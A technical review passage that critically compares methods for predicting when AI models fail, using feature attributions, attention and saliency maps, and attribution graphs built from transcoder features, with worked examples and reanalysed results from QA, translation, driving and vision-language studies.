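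The top rows of the table largely explain why only SQuAD-Adv shows a large gain. Ranking by the top probability is 14.6 points better than a random order on TriviaQA but only 2.9 points better on SQuAD-Adv, because the added sentence is meant to mislead the model into giving a wrong answer, often with high confidence. This leaves a lot of room for another signal. The SQuAD-Adv failures also share a mechanism that the attributions can detect, since the added sentence usually names the wrong person or place. The attribution of proper nouns in the question was the most important feature on SQuAD-Adv, ahead of the top probability, which ranked first on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

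The 6.4 points measure how well attributions expose a trap whose design the researchers knew, so the gains of 1 to 2 points are a better guide to ordinary questions from a new source.

Ye and Durrett also tested a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On QNLI, where the task is to tell whether a sentence answers a question, a predictor scored 59.5 with the class probabilities alone and 82.6 with LIME. The control scored 82.0, so almost all of the 23-point gain was possible without the explanations. SHAP added nothing. The base model was right only half the time on this two-way task, so predicting its failures amounts to solving the task from scratch, and noun overlap between the two sentences is a good clue to the answer.

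### How far the predictor transfers and how much data it needs

Transfer was limited to similar kinds of data. A LIME predictor trained on HotpotQA scored 77.9 on TriviaQA, and one trained on TriviaQA scored 77.0 on HotpotQA. Both scores are more than a point above the baseline of ranking answers by the model's largest probability. Predictors transferred between SQuAD-Adv and either of the other two datasets did worse than this baseline in both directions. The one trained on SQuAD-Adv scored 71.4 on HotpotQA, where the baseline scores 75.7. Learning to spot added sentences with wrong names can evidently make a predictor worse on passages that have none. Ye and Durrett found no sign of transfer between the two sentence-pair tasks.

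A second experiment had a better outcome, with the LIME predictor scoring 91.7 and the control 85.1. The training data mixed 1,000 ordinary SQuAD questions with 1,000 HotpotQA questions, and the test data mixed SQuAD with SQuAD-Adv. Training on ordinary SQuAD questions may explain the improvement, since SQuAD-Adv uses the same kind of passage with one sentence added.

Attributions also helped when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled answers instead of 500, the control performed worse than the largest probability on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, while the LIME predictor still performed slightly better. This is a little surprising because the LIME predictor has nearly twice as many features.

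Someone with access to the model's weights can instead use the labels to train the base model itself. With the same 500 examples, this gave an area of 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA using only the retrained model's largest probability, well above the LIME predictor. LIME was ahead only on TriviaQA, by about one point. The case for attributions is therefore strongest when the builder can query the base model cheaply but cannot change it.

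### Attribution entropy as a sign of hallucination

Tang and colleagues studied a Romanian–English translation model that sometimes produced fluent English unrelated to the source. They labelled a translation as a hallucination when human raters scored it below 25 out of 100, and as correct when the score was above 85, which gave 567 and 3,134 sentences. They then computed integrated gradients for every generated token and gave the entropies of the attributions to XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It identified hallucinated tokens with an F1 of 0.61. (For a classifier, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

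The entropy over the source words averaged 3.91 for hallucinated tokens and 3.51 for correct ones, with standard deviations of about 0.5. If both distributions are roughly normal, these figures imply an AUROC of about 0.71 for this signal alone. That is respectable, but excluding all translations of middling quality made the task easier than it would be in use. Sentence length could also explain the difference in entropy. If the entropies are in nats and the weight is spread evenly over the source words, hallucinated sentences that were 50% longer would produce the same difference of 0.40. The comparison also doesn't include a classifier based on output confidence.

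The labels applied to whole sentences, so every word of a hallucinated translation counted as hallucinated, including harmless ones. In correct translations, the classifier's false alarms included frequent words such as "at" and "the", which a model can often predict from the English it has already written. Wide attributions over the source are normal for such words.

Snyder and colleagues compared attributions directly with other signals. They asked six open models, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, short factual questions from four sets: trivia, capitals, company founders and places of birth. For each kind of signal they trained a separate classifier on a random 80% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 20%. These are the averages of their results over the 24 pairs of model and question set:

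| Signal, at the first generated token | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.34–0.68 |
| Output probabilities | 0.65 | 0.59–0.72 |
| Attention scores | 0.71 | 0.61–0.81 |
| Layer activations | 0.73 | 0.64–0.80 |

Attention and activations clearly performed best, and integrated gradients were no better than guessing. Combining all four signals did not help. On the three larger models, where Snyder and colleagues tried it, the combined classifier averaged 0.62, compared with 0.74 for activations alone on the same sets. A combined classifier can in principle ignore useless inputs, but this one had thousands of inputs and mixed two kinds of network. Snyder and colleagues suggest that it may have needed special care in training.

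The entropy hypothesis also did poorly. In the paper's two examples, Falcon-40B's attributions concentrated on "town" and "island" when it correctly placed the town of Sliema in Malta, but spread over the whole question when it named the wrong Scottish hero. Across the data, however, wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on trivia and slightly lower entropy on the other sets. On those other sets, a fixed rule that flags high entropy would do slightly worse than chance.

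The result for integrated gradients may understate how useful the attributions are, because Snyder and colleagues explained only the first token of the answer. In 96% of the responses this token was a line break, so the attributions mostly describe why the model started a new line. The activations at that point can already contain information about the coming answer, so the choice of token affects them less. This fits the argument in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that what an attribution means depends on what it is supposed to explain. The choice of token can't fully explain the result, however, since the researchers also report that preliminary tests with all generated tokens brought no meaningful improvement.

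The AUROC of 0.34 for the capitals set with OPT-6.7B is also odd. With about 2,000 test questions, a useless signal should score within a few hundredths of 0.5, and reversing this classifier's scores would give 0.66. This hints at a problem in fitting the classifier, a four-layer recurrent network, rather than a lack of information in the attributions.

### What recent failures reveal about the method

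Choosing which output to explain is harder when answers are long. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the first token at which a model departs from a correct solution. They then measure how much each input word contributes to the difference in score between this wrong token and a correct alternative. This aims to explain why the model preferred one token to the other, and cancels out whatever supports both equally.

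Tan and colleagues applied the attribution method to 926 failures on standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks, where inputs averaged over 12,000 tokens. A failure counted as clean only if the model clearly preferred the wrong token and an alternative token put it back on a correct path. Only 17% to 41% of the failures on each test met both conditions, about 196 in all. Tan and colleagues conclude that the attributions were informative for some of these failures but that the method is "not universally applicable".

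Their method diagnoses known failures and needs the correct token, which a failure predictor doesn't have. The builder could substitute the model's second choice, but it would not always be correct, and many failures have no single decisive token.

### Word classes in generated text

Word-class sums have since worked better in hallucination detection. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer from retrieved documents, and counts an answer as a failure if it contains something inconsistent with those documents. It divides each generated token's probability among seven sources: the question, the documents, the earlier part of the answer, the current token, the feed-forward layers (which hold much of what the model learned in training), the final normalisation step and the initial embedding.

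The method converts the network's internal state before and after each component into a probability for the token, and records the change as that component's contribution. It divides attention's contribution among the parts of the text according to how much attention weight each part receives. It then averages the contributions from each of the seven sources over each of 18 word classes, such as nouns or numerals. This gives $7 \times 18 = 126$ signals, which go to five XGBoost classifiers.

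The grouping solves the problem that Tang and colleagues ran into with "at" and "the". Writing "the" without any help from the documents is normal, while writing a name that way is suspicious. Compared with averages over all tokens, the word classes raised F1 by 1.8 to 4.6 points on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers with human labels for hallucination. On the same dataset, the method had a higher AUROC than the best competitor for four of five base models, by 0.02 to 0.07, and was level with it on Llama 3 8B. The competitors included probes on hidden states. (Lu and colleagues also report results on a smaller dataset, Dolly, but the table there lists an AUC of −0.0089 for one method, an impossible value for an AUROC, so that comparison is hard to use.)

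The seven contributions to a token add up to its output probability by construction. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because low confidence is itself a sign of hallucination. It also means that the average output probability of nouns, of numerals and so on can be computed from the 126 signals. Their main comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses only these 18 averages, a control that would follow from Ye and Durrett's design. Grouping tokens by word type clearly helps, but it might help just as much when applied to plain confidence, which would make the attributions unnecessary.

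The signals also vary between closely related models. A large contribution of the final normalisation to numerals indicated hallucination in Llama 2 7B but a factual answer in Llama 2 13B, so anyone building a predictor would need new labelled cases for each base model. Extracting the signals takes about 20 seconds per answer with the researchers' own code. According to *RePPL* (2025), the older attribution methods, which use gradients or many altered inputs, require too much computation to detect hallucinations in real time.

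### Comparing the attributions of two models

Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, take a different approach and compare what two models rely on. Their base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, predicts from hospital records whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury. A second model, XGBoost trained on 8,000 admissions, makes the same prediction. SHAP gives the five most important features for XGBoost, while the language model simply has to name its own five. The main signal is the disagreement between the rankings,

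$$\text{ADS} = 1 - \tau(R_A, R_B)$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, so 0 means the same order and 2 the opposite. The failure predictor also reads the overlap of the two lists, whether the top features match, whether the models agree on the direction of each feature's effect, the confidence of both models, and the difference between the two confidences.

| Failure predictor | AUROC | Calibration error |
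|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence of the language model | 0.533 | 0.254 |
| Logistic regression on all signals | 0.551 | 0.043 |
| XGBoost on all signals, rescaled | 0.710 | 0.080 |

Logistic regression adds up the signals with fixed weights, while boosted trees can also fit curves and interactions. The gap between 0.551 and 0.710 is thin evidence that the attribution signals interact, though Dasula and colleagues take it as confirmation. The language model was wrong on about 95 of the 300 test patients. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.48 to 0.62 and 0.64 to 0.78, so chance in the test cases alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But these intervals assume a predictor fixed beforehand. The paper mentions cross-validation without giving the number of folds, the variation between them or how the researchers chose the trees' settings. With only about 95 failures, a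 flexible method can gain a lot from such choices.

Part of the gap can be explained without interactions between signals, by a nonlinear relationship between a single signal and the failure rate. The language model was right on 54% of patients when XGBoost had low confidence, 74% when it had medium confidence and 65% when it had high confidence. Logistic regression can only fit a failure rate that rises or falls across the whole range of confidence. Ranking the three groups from low to high confidence gives an AUROC of 0.50. Ranking them by their actual failure rates raises it to 0.58, which is already higher than the full logistic regression achieved, without using any attributions. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another error predictor, where a linear classifier and a small neural network relied on different signals from the same set.

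The attributions are also doubtful because they are only the language model's self-reports of which features it used. When the researchers put XGBoost's top features into the prompt without any solved examples, agreement on the direction of effects rose from 60% to nearly 100%, but accuracy only rose from 49% to 52%. The model repeated the list and mostly kept its predictions. In the condition used to train the failure predictor, the two models' top features matched for only 1% of patients, about three people, so that signal can hardly have contributed anything.

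A much simpler signal is whether the two models give the same yes-or-no answer. Dasula and colleagues report that both were right on 65.3% of patients, XGBoost alone on 17.0%, the language model alone on 3.0% and neither on 14.7%. The models disagree only when exactly one is right, which happened for 60 patients, and the language model was wrong on 51 of these. Flagging every disagreement catches 51 of the language model's 95 failures with 9 false alarms, giving an AUROC of 0.75. This rule correctly predicts whether the language model is right for 82% of patients, compared with 77% for the boosted trees. The paper does not include this baseline or a version of the predictor without the attribution signals.

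## Signals from saliency and attention maps

A saliency map can contain thousands of attributions, whereas a question has perhaps ten. A builder can train a second network on labelled cases to recognise whole maps that precede errors, or reduce each map to a few statistics, such as how widely it spreads. The second network can detect patterns that nobody thought to measure, but it needs many labelled failures. Statistics need few or no labels, but they discard most of the map.

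Vision-language models, which write text from an image and a text prompt, also provide attention maps. These contain the attention weights from a word the model is writing to each patch of the image.

### Entropy, clusters and distance

Let $p_i$ be the share of the map that falls on patch $i$, so that the shares of all $n$ patches sum to one.

**Spatial entropy**, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is the same calculation as attribution entropy, with patches in place of words.

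**Cluster count** measures how many separate bright regions the map has. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the patches that make up the top 30% of the attention, counts the groups of touching patches, and subtracts one for the dominant group, so a count of 0 means a single focus.

These two maps, in percent, show the difference:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4&4&4&4\\ 4&22&22&4\\ 4&4&4&4\\ 4&4&4&4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 22&4&4&4\\ 4&4&4&4\\ 4&4&4&4\\ 4&4&4&22 \end{pmatrix}$$

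Maps $A$ and $B$ both have an entropy of $2(0.22)(1.51) + 14(0.04)(3.22) = 2.47$ nats, out of a maximum of $\ln 16 = 2.77$, because entropy does not depend on where the patches are. Each bright patch holds 22% of the total, so both are needed to reach the 30% threshold. The two bright patches touch in $A$, which gives a cluster count of 0, and lie in opposite corners in $B$, which gives a count of 1.

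**Map distance** measures how much a map differs from those seen in normal operation. A simple version is the mean squared difference from a typical normal map. If $A$ is the typical map, $B$ differs from it by 18 points on four patches, so its distance is $4 \times 18^2 / 16 = 81$. Researchers more often use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on normal maps rebuilds unusual ones badly, so the rebuilding error serves as the distance. Map distance needs no labelled failures, but it measures unfamiliarity, which only partly overlaps with failure.

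None of these formulas uses the question, so a map sharply focused on the wrong object can have the same entropy and cluster count as one focused on the right object.

### Early work on driving

Mohseni and colleagues trained a student network to predict a steering model's errors using only whole saliency maps as input. The steering model, PilotNet, predicts a steering angle from a camera image, and they trained it on 54,000 frames from one front camera. For each frame, they computed a saliency map from PilotNet's layer activations and recorded how far its predicted angle was from the correct one. The student had the same architecture as PilotNet and started from its convolutional layers. The researchers deliberately trained PilotNet weakly so that the student had enough errors to learn from.

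Their baseline was the same student network trained on the camera images instead of the maps. With an error above five degrees as the failure, the two versions caught these shares of the failures:

| Steering angle | Saliency maps | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps had a clear advantage only on straight roads and gentle curves. Even there, the comparison leaves out false alarms. A predictor that always warns would catch 100% of the failures, so the student with the maps may have done better only because it warned more often. Mohseni and colleagues also didn't compare their method with an estimate of PilotNet's uncertainty, which would have taken extra work because PilotNet outputs one angle and no probabilities. The predicted angle is already available, however, and could be a useful baseline because PilotNet's errors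 grew with the curvature of the road.

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) needed no labelled failures because they scored how unusual each map was. They call these attention maps, but compute them from gradients averaged over 20 noisy copies of each image. They tested three scores: the map's average brightness, its average change from one frame to the next, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the map. They fitted a probability distribution to the scores from normal, sunny driving in a simulator and set the warning threshold at its 95th percentile. The best version warns the driver when the highest score in a one-second window exceeds this threshold.

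The test set contained 349 failures in which the simulated car left the road. About a third happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness. The rest came from defective copies of the steering network, for example copies trained on wrong labels. The only baseline was SelfOracle, an earlier system that applies an autoencoder to the camera images. These are averages over all conditions, for warnings one to three seconds ahead:

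| Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness of the map | 55% | 89% |
| Change between frames | 44% | 99% |
| Rebuilding error of the map | 44% | 96% |
| SelfOracle (rebuilding error of the camera image) | 31% | 86% |

The maps again did better than the images, but it's less clear that this is because they show where the network "looks". Average brightness ignores position, and so does the score for change as the paper defines it:

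$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_{t,i} - h_{t-1,i}) = \bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_{t-1}$$

Here $h_{t,i}$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in frame $t$, and $\bar{h}_t$ is the average over all $N$ pixels. If the bright area moves from the road to the trees without changing its total brightness, this score is zero.

All three map scores caught 99% to 100% of the defective networks' failures, whether one, two or three seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues attribute this stability to the networks' constantly high uncertainty. But they set the threshold using the intact network, so a defective network's scores could exceed it much of the time, even when the network drives safely. The scores would then help identify a defective network but not predict when it will fail.

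The threshold would also be hard to use on a real road. If 5% of one-second windows exceed it in normal driving, the driver gets about three false alarms a minute. *ThirdEye* also doesn't include a baseline that uses the steering network's uncertainty. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) later compared uncertainty-based methods with both ThirdEye and SelfOracle, and described the map scores as "only a proxy of the true uncertainty".

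### The VLM Reliability Probe

Mann and colleagues tested whether a tightly focused attention map indicates a trustworthy answer. Their study, the VLM Reliability Probe, covers three open vision-language models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The pooled set of 3,090 questions includes 1,000 from POPE (a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture), 90 open-ended questions from LLaVA-Bench, and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. The researchers averaged the attention over all heads and all words of the answer to get one map per layer.

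Whether the answer was right had almost no correlation with cluster count (0.001, 95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) or spatial entropy (−0.012, 95% interval −0.047 to 0.024). Correlation can miss a nonlinear relation, so Mann and colleagues also trained an ensemble of decision trees on 11 attention features, but it predicted correctness with an accuracy of only 52% to 55%. Self-consistency over ten sampled answers was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.429. When all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time.

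This is strong evidence against using the sharpness of an averaged map as a general failure signal, but weaker evidence that attention contains no information about failure.

One reason is that the best number of clusters depends on the question. A model counting three baseball players should attend to three places, while a model answering a question about one dog needs to attend to only one. If more clusters are a good sign in counting and a bad sign elsewhere, the two effects can cancel out when the tasks are pooled. In an example from the paper, the map had three clusters for three players, but the model answered "four" with a probability of 92%. The cluster count looks normal by itself, but comparing it with the answer would have exposed the error.

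The trees' accuracy of 52% to 55% is also hard to interpret without knowing the share of correct answers in the test data. The three base models were right on 67.6%, 78.6% and 28.8% of questions. If the test data had the same proportions, always guessing the more common outcome would be right at least 67.6% of the time, and the trees would do worse than that. Mann and colleagues describe their result as near chance, which is accurate only if the test data had about as many right answers as wrong ones.

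Some results in the paper are better than chance. Attention in the heads with the most influence on the output explained up to 8% of the variance in PaliGemma's correctness, compared with less than 1% for the other two models. The 8% corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, which would mean an AUROC of about 0.69 for a single score with roughly normal distributions. It is the maximum over several selections of heads, so it is probably somewhat optimistic.

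The appendix describes a test that uses whole maps. A neural network with three layers received the maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA, with 576 patches each, or 18,432 numbers per answer. The comparison for LLaVA was:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cluster count | 0.501 |
| Spatial entropy | 0.504 |
| Linear probe on the last hidden state | 0.620 |
| Neural network on the whole attention maps | 0.725 |
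| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.784 |

The whole maps evidently contain information about failure that the two statistics lose. The network may have learned to recognise good attention, or it may have used the maps to infer the type of question, since some types are harder than others. The researchers report this test only for LLaVA.

Mann and colleagues recommend probes on the hidden states instead, but the evidence for these is uneven too. The best probe on LLaVA has an AUROC of 0.956 in the main text, far above the 0.620 in the appendix. A different layer and a nonlinear probe may explain some of the difference. The main results also list the same values for POPE and LLaVA-Bench: 0.956, 0.738 and 0.971 for the three models. Three matches to the third decimal are very unlikely for two separate tests, especially since the paper's usual 80/20 split would leave only 18 of the 90 LLaVA-Bench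 questions for testing. The appendix doesn't explain the match, so it's safer to count these values as one result.

On two further benchmarks, VQA v2 (general questions about images) and TextVQA (questions about text in images), output confidence had a higher AUROC than the probe in half of the cases:

| Base model | VQA v2: confidence | VQA v2: probe | TextVQA: confidence | TextVQA: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
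| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

On POPE, by contrast, output confidence scored only 0.53 to 0.55. The output probabilities are the best signal in the table for PaliGemma, but they would seem useless from the POPE results alone.

### Why attention can matter without revealing errors

Attention affects the answers. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They report no control that masked the same number of random patches, so some of the loss may come from hiding that much of the image.

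Even if the whole drop in accuracy came from losing the attended patches, the maps could still be useless for predicting failure. A signal predicts failure only if it differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model attends to the relevant object in 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Hiding the object would cause many new errors, but knowing that the model attended to it would not help predict whether the answer was right. The model's errors on intact images would come from later steps, where it interprets what it has read from the image.

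In one of the paper's examples, PaliGemma answered "No" when asked whether a dog on a surfboard was wearing a collar, although the dog's red collar was clearly visible. The attention map had a single focus and one of the lowest entropies in the dataset, so both statistics suggested a reliable answer. The probability of "Yes" rose over the first ten layers, then fell again by layer 14. Output confidence would have been a useful warning, because the model gave "No" a probability of only 54.6%.

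A model can also answer correctly when its attention is scattered. For example, it may need to use the whole image to decide whether a picture shows a rainy day. Mann and colleagues found scattered maps in 22% of correct answers and nearly ideal maps in 15% of failures. Exceptions are therefore common, but measuring how well the maps separate correct answers from failures would also require the share of scattered maps among failures and of nearly ideal maps among correct answers.

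### Attention to the image in captions

Attention has predicted errors much better in image captions, where researchers score each object word separately. They use photographs from MS COCO, which lists the objects in each one, and count a word as a failure if it names an object that isn't there. The most successful attention signal here is the total attention weight from the word to all image patches. It measures how much the model uses the image, while entropy and cluster count describe only how attention is distributed within it.

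Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, combine the total with a modified entropy. Ordinary spatial entropy is high when attention covers a large sofa evenly, even though the model is attending to only one thing. Song and colleagues therefore use a second network to divide the image into classes, such as sofa, dog and floor, and add up the attention on each class before computing the entropy. Attention spread evenly over 100 patches of sofa has a patch entropy of $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats but a class entropy of zero. The reliability score for a word is

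$$R = M\,(1 - E)$$

where $M$ is the total attention to the image and $E$ is the class entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The researchers average $R$ over the heads and the middle layers, where real and hallucinated objects differed most.

On captions for 1,000 images, this score had an AUROC of 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.757 for the 13B version. The best baseline, a score based on total image attention, had 0.749 and 0.747. The class entropy seems to add only 0.01 to 0.02, and most of the performance comes from how much the word attends to the image. Even on captions, plain entropy barely differs between real and hallucinated words. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) reports differences in two older models so small that the chart multiplies them by 1,000.

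### Attention or word position

Total attention has a cheap rival that Song and colleagues didn't test. Models tend to name the obvious objects first and to hallucinate later in the caption, when attention to the image has also fallen. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, therefore tested the position of the word, divided by the length of the caption, as a failure signal on 5,000 images. These are the AUROCs:

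| Base model | Total image attention | Word position | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.811 | 0.847 | 0.734 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.814 | 0.846 | 0.736 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.825 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.810 | 0.778 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.793 | 0.742 | 0.685 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.762 | 0.727 | 0.673 |

Attention and word position both did better than output entropy for every model, even though word position doesn't use the image or any of the model's internals. On average, attention was ahead of position by less than 0.01. Position was equal or better for the three oldest models, while attention was ahead by 0.03 to 0.05 for the others.

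Chen and colleagues then directly tested whether the attention score depends on a word's position in the caption. They deleted the sentences before a word, which moved it earlier, and compared this with replacing those sentences with neutral text. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained about 93% of the resulting change in the attention score. When they replaced the photograph with a blank grey image and kept the caption, the score separated real from hallucinated objects nearly as well as before. A score that depended on whether the caption matched the image should have dropped to chance. The score fell to near chance when they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, which made the model hallucinate earlier in the caption.

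Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found that the relation between attention and hallucination can even reverse. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, real objects received more image attention on average than hallucinated ones. But when the researchers compared words at the same position, hallucinated objects usually received as much or more. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

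| Position in the caption | Attention for real objects | Attention for hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 (80% of words) | 11 (20% of words) |
| Late | 5 (20% of words) | 6 (80% of words) |
| Average | 9 | 7 |

Hallucinated objects receive more attention in both rows, but their overall average is lower because most of them come late, where attention is lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Repeated mentions also distort the comparison, because models attend less to the image when they mention an object again, and they repeat real objects more often. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference in average attention largely disappeared.

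Averaging attention over heads may remove useful information. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) links hallucinated objects to heads attending to different parts of the image, which a single averaged map can't show. Zohrabi and colleagues gave a small neural network the separate attention values of each head and layer, together with output confidence, word position and the number of mentions. This predictor reached an AUROC of 0.935 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The best earlier method reached 0.902, but on a different sample of images.

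Attention values improved the predictor, but much less than word position and number of mentions, which can be read directly from the caption. When the predictor used all the signals to choose or edit captions, 19.4% of the captions still contained a hallucinated object. Removing only the attention values for individual heads and layers raised the share to 22.0%, while removing only word position and number of mentions raised it to 36.1%.

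## Signals from internal features and attribution graphs

An attention map shows which parts of the input a network reads from, but not what it computes from them. To get signals from that computation, researchers first turn the network's activations into units with a recognisable meaning. They can then count the active units, measure how strongly each is active, or trace how they influence one another and the output.

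### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Llama 3.1 8B represents each token in each layer as 4,096 numbers. A single one of these numbers usually has no clear meaning, because the network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list $h$ of $d$ activations as a longer list $z$ of $D$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$:

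$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries. Researchers call each entry of $z$ a feature and name it after the inputs on which it is active, such as "multiplication" or "tumour".

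A transcoder has the same structure but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can take the MLP's place in the network. The MLP is the feed-forward network in each transformer layer that processes each token separately after the attention heads have moved information between tokens.

As with attributions, the builder needs labelled cases to find out which features vary with failure.

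### From features to a graph

An attribution graph connects the features that are active for one prediction. Its nodes are these features, the input tokens and the most likely next tokens. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, define the weight of the edge from feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer as

$$w_{ij} = a_i\, v_{\text{in},j}^{\top} J_{ij}\, v_{\text{out},i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The vector $v_{\text{out},i}$ is what this feature adds to the token's representation, $v_{\text{in},j}$ is the direction that feature $j$ responds to, and $J_{ij}$ describes how the parts of the network between the two features pass on what feature $i$ adds. If feature $i$ has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the input of feature $j$, the edge weight is 0.6.

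These contributions add up exactly only if the computation between the features is linear. The researchers therefore fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had for this input, so the graph doesn't show why an attention head attended to one token rather than another. If the model fails because it attended to the wrong number in the question, the graph shows only the computation that followed that error.

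Transcoders also never reproduce an MLP perfectly. The graph includes the missing part as error nodes, which have edges like any other node but no interpretation. Suppose feature $j$ receives 0.6 from one feature, −0.1 from another and 0.3 from an error node. He and colleagues measure the weight of the unexplained part as

$$\eta = \frac{\sum \lvert w\rvert \text{ over edges from error nodes}}{\sum \lvert w\rvert \text{ over edges from features}}$$

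which is $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$ for these three edges. They expect a high ratio to indicate a fragile computation. It could also mean that the input differs from the text used to train the transcoders, in which case the signal would measure unfamiliarity.

### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao and colleagues at Meta use attribution graphs to predict whether a single reasoning step is wrong, a method they call Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve generated Boolean expressions, generated arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They split each solution into steps and discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number from an earlier step should count as correct. For the generated problems, they kept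 only steps that a judge model and a program labeled the same way.

The method then has five stages:

1. The researchers replace the MLP in every layer with a transcoder. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active for any one token. Training them took 10 billion tokens of text and 32 H200 GPUs.
2. At the last token of a reasoning step, they trace influence backwards from up to ten likely next tokens, through at most 4,096 features, to the input.
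3. They prune the graph to the nodes and edges that account for a set share of the influence on the output, for example 80%.
4. They summarise the graph in three families of statistics.
5. They train gradient-boosted trees on these statistics to tell wrong steps from right ones.

| Family | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Global | Number of active features, number of nodes left after pruning, probability of the most likely next token, entropy of the output |
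| Node | Mean, maximum and spread of the activations, mean influence on the output, influence of the error nodes, number of active features in each layer |
| Topological | Number and weight of edges, density, how many paths run through the busiest nodes, number of disconnected parts, shortest path from input to output |

At the last token of a step, the network is already choosing what to write next, so the graph describes a computation that happens after the model has written the wrong number. When Zhao and colleagues used the last token before the step instead, AUROC fell from 92.47% to 85.95% on arithmetic and from 75.87% to 68.66% on Boolean problems, but stayed at about 70% on GSM8K. Despite the lower accuracy on two datasets, the earlier graph could be used to warn the user before the model writes the wrong step.

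### Results against confidence scores

The best competing method was the energy score on arithmetic and GSM8K, and the largest output probability on Boolean problems. The energy score is the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials of the model's raw output scores.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Share that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
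| AUROC of the best baseline | 58.81% | 76.45% | 62.55% |
| AUROC of CRV | 75.87% | 92.47% | 70.17% |

CRV's strongest result by far was on arithmetic, where its AUPR was 28.92%, compared with 5.59% for the best baseline and 1.2% for random guessing. CRV was also well ahead when the researchers compared the methods separately on expressions with five, seven and ten operators. The separate comparisons matter because longer expressions produce more errors, so a predictor could do well just by recognising them.

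The advantage is less useful in practice on GSM8K, where CRV flags about 80% of the correct steps when set to catch 95% of the wrong ones. The Boolean result is uncertain because a fifth of the data contains only about 50 wrong steps, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±8 points.

The confidence baselines are weaker than they could be. They use the output scores at only the last token in the step, so they can miss low confidence at earlier tokens. An obvious alternative would be the lowest token probability anywhere in the step, which requires no extra model runs. The baselines are also fixed formulas, whereas CRV was trained on labelled failures.

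A rough calculation suggests how much training could help the baselines. If the largest probability, perplexity (which is high when the tokens have low probability), entropy and energy were independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the best combination of the four would have an AUROC of about 62% on Boolean problems, 81% on arithmetic and 66% on GSM8K. The four scores overlap heavily, which would lower these figures, though a nonlinear classifier might raise them. The advantage on arithmetic would probably hold in a comparison with trained baselines, but the one on GSM8K might not.

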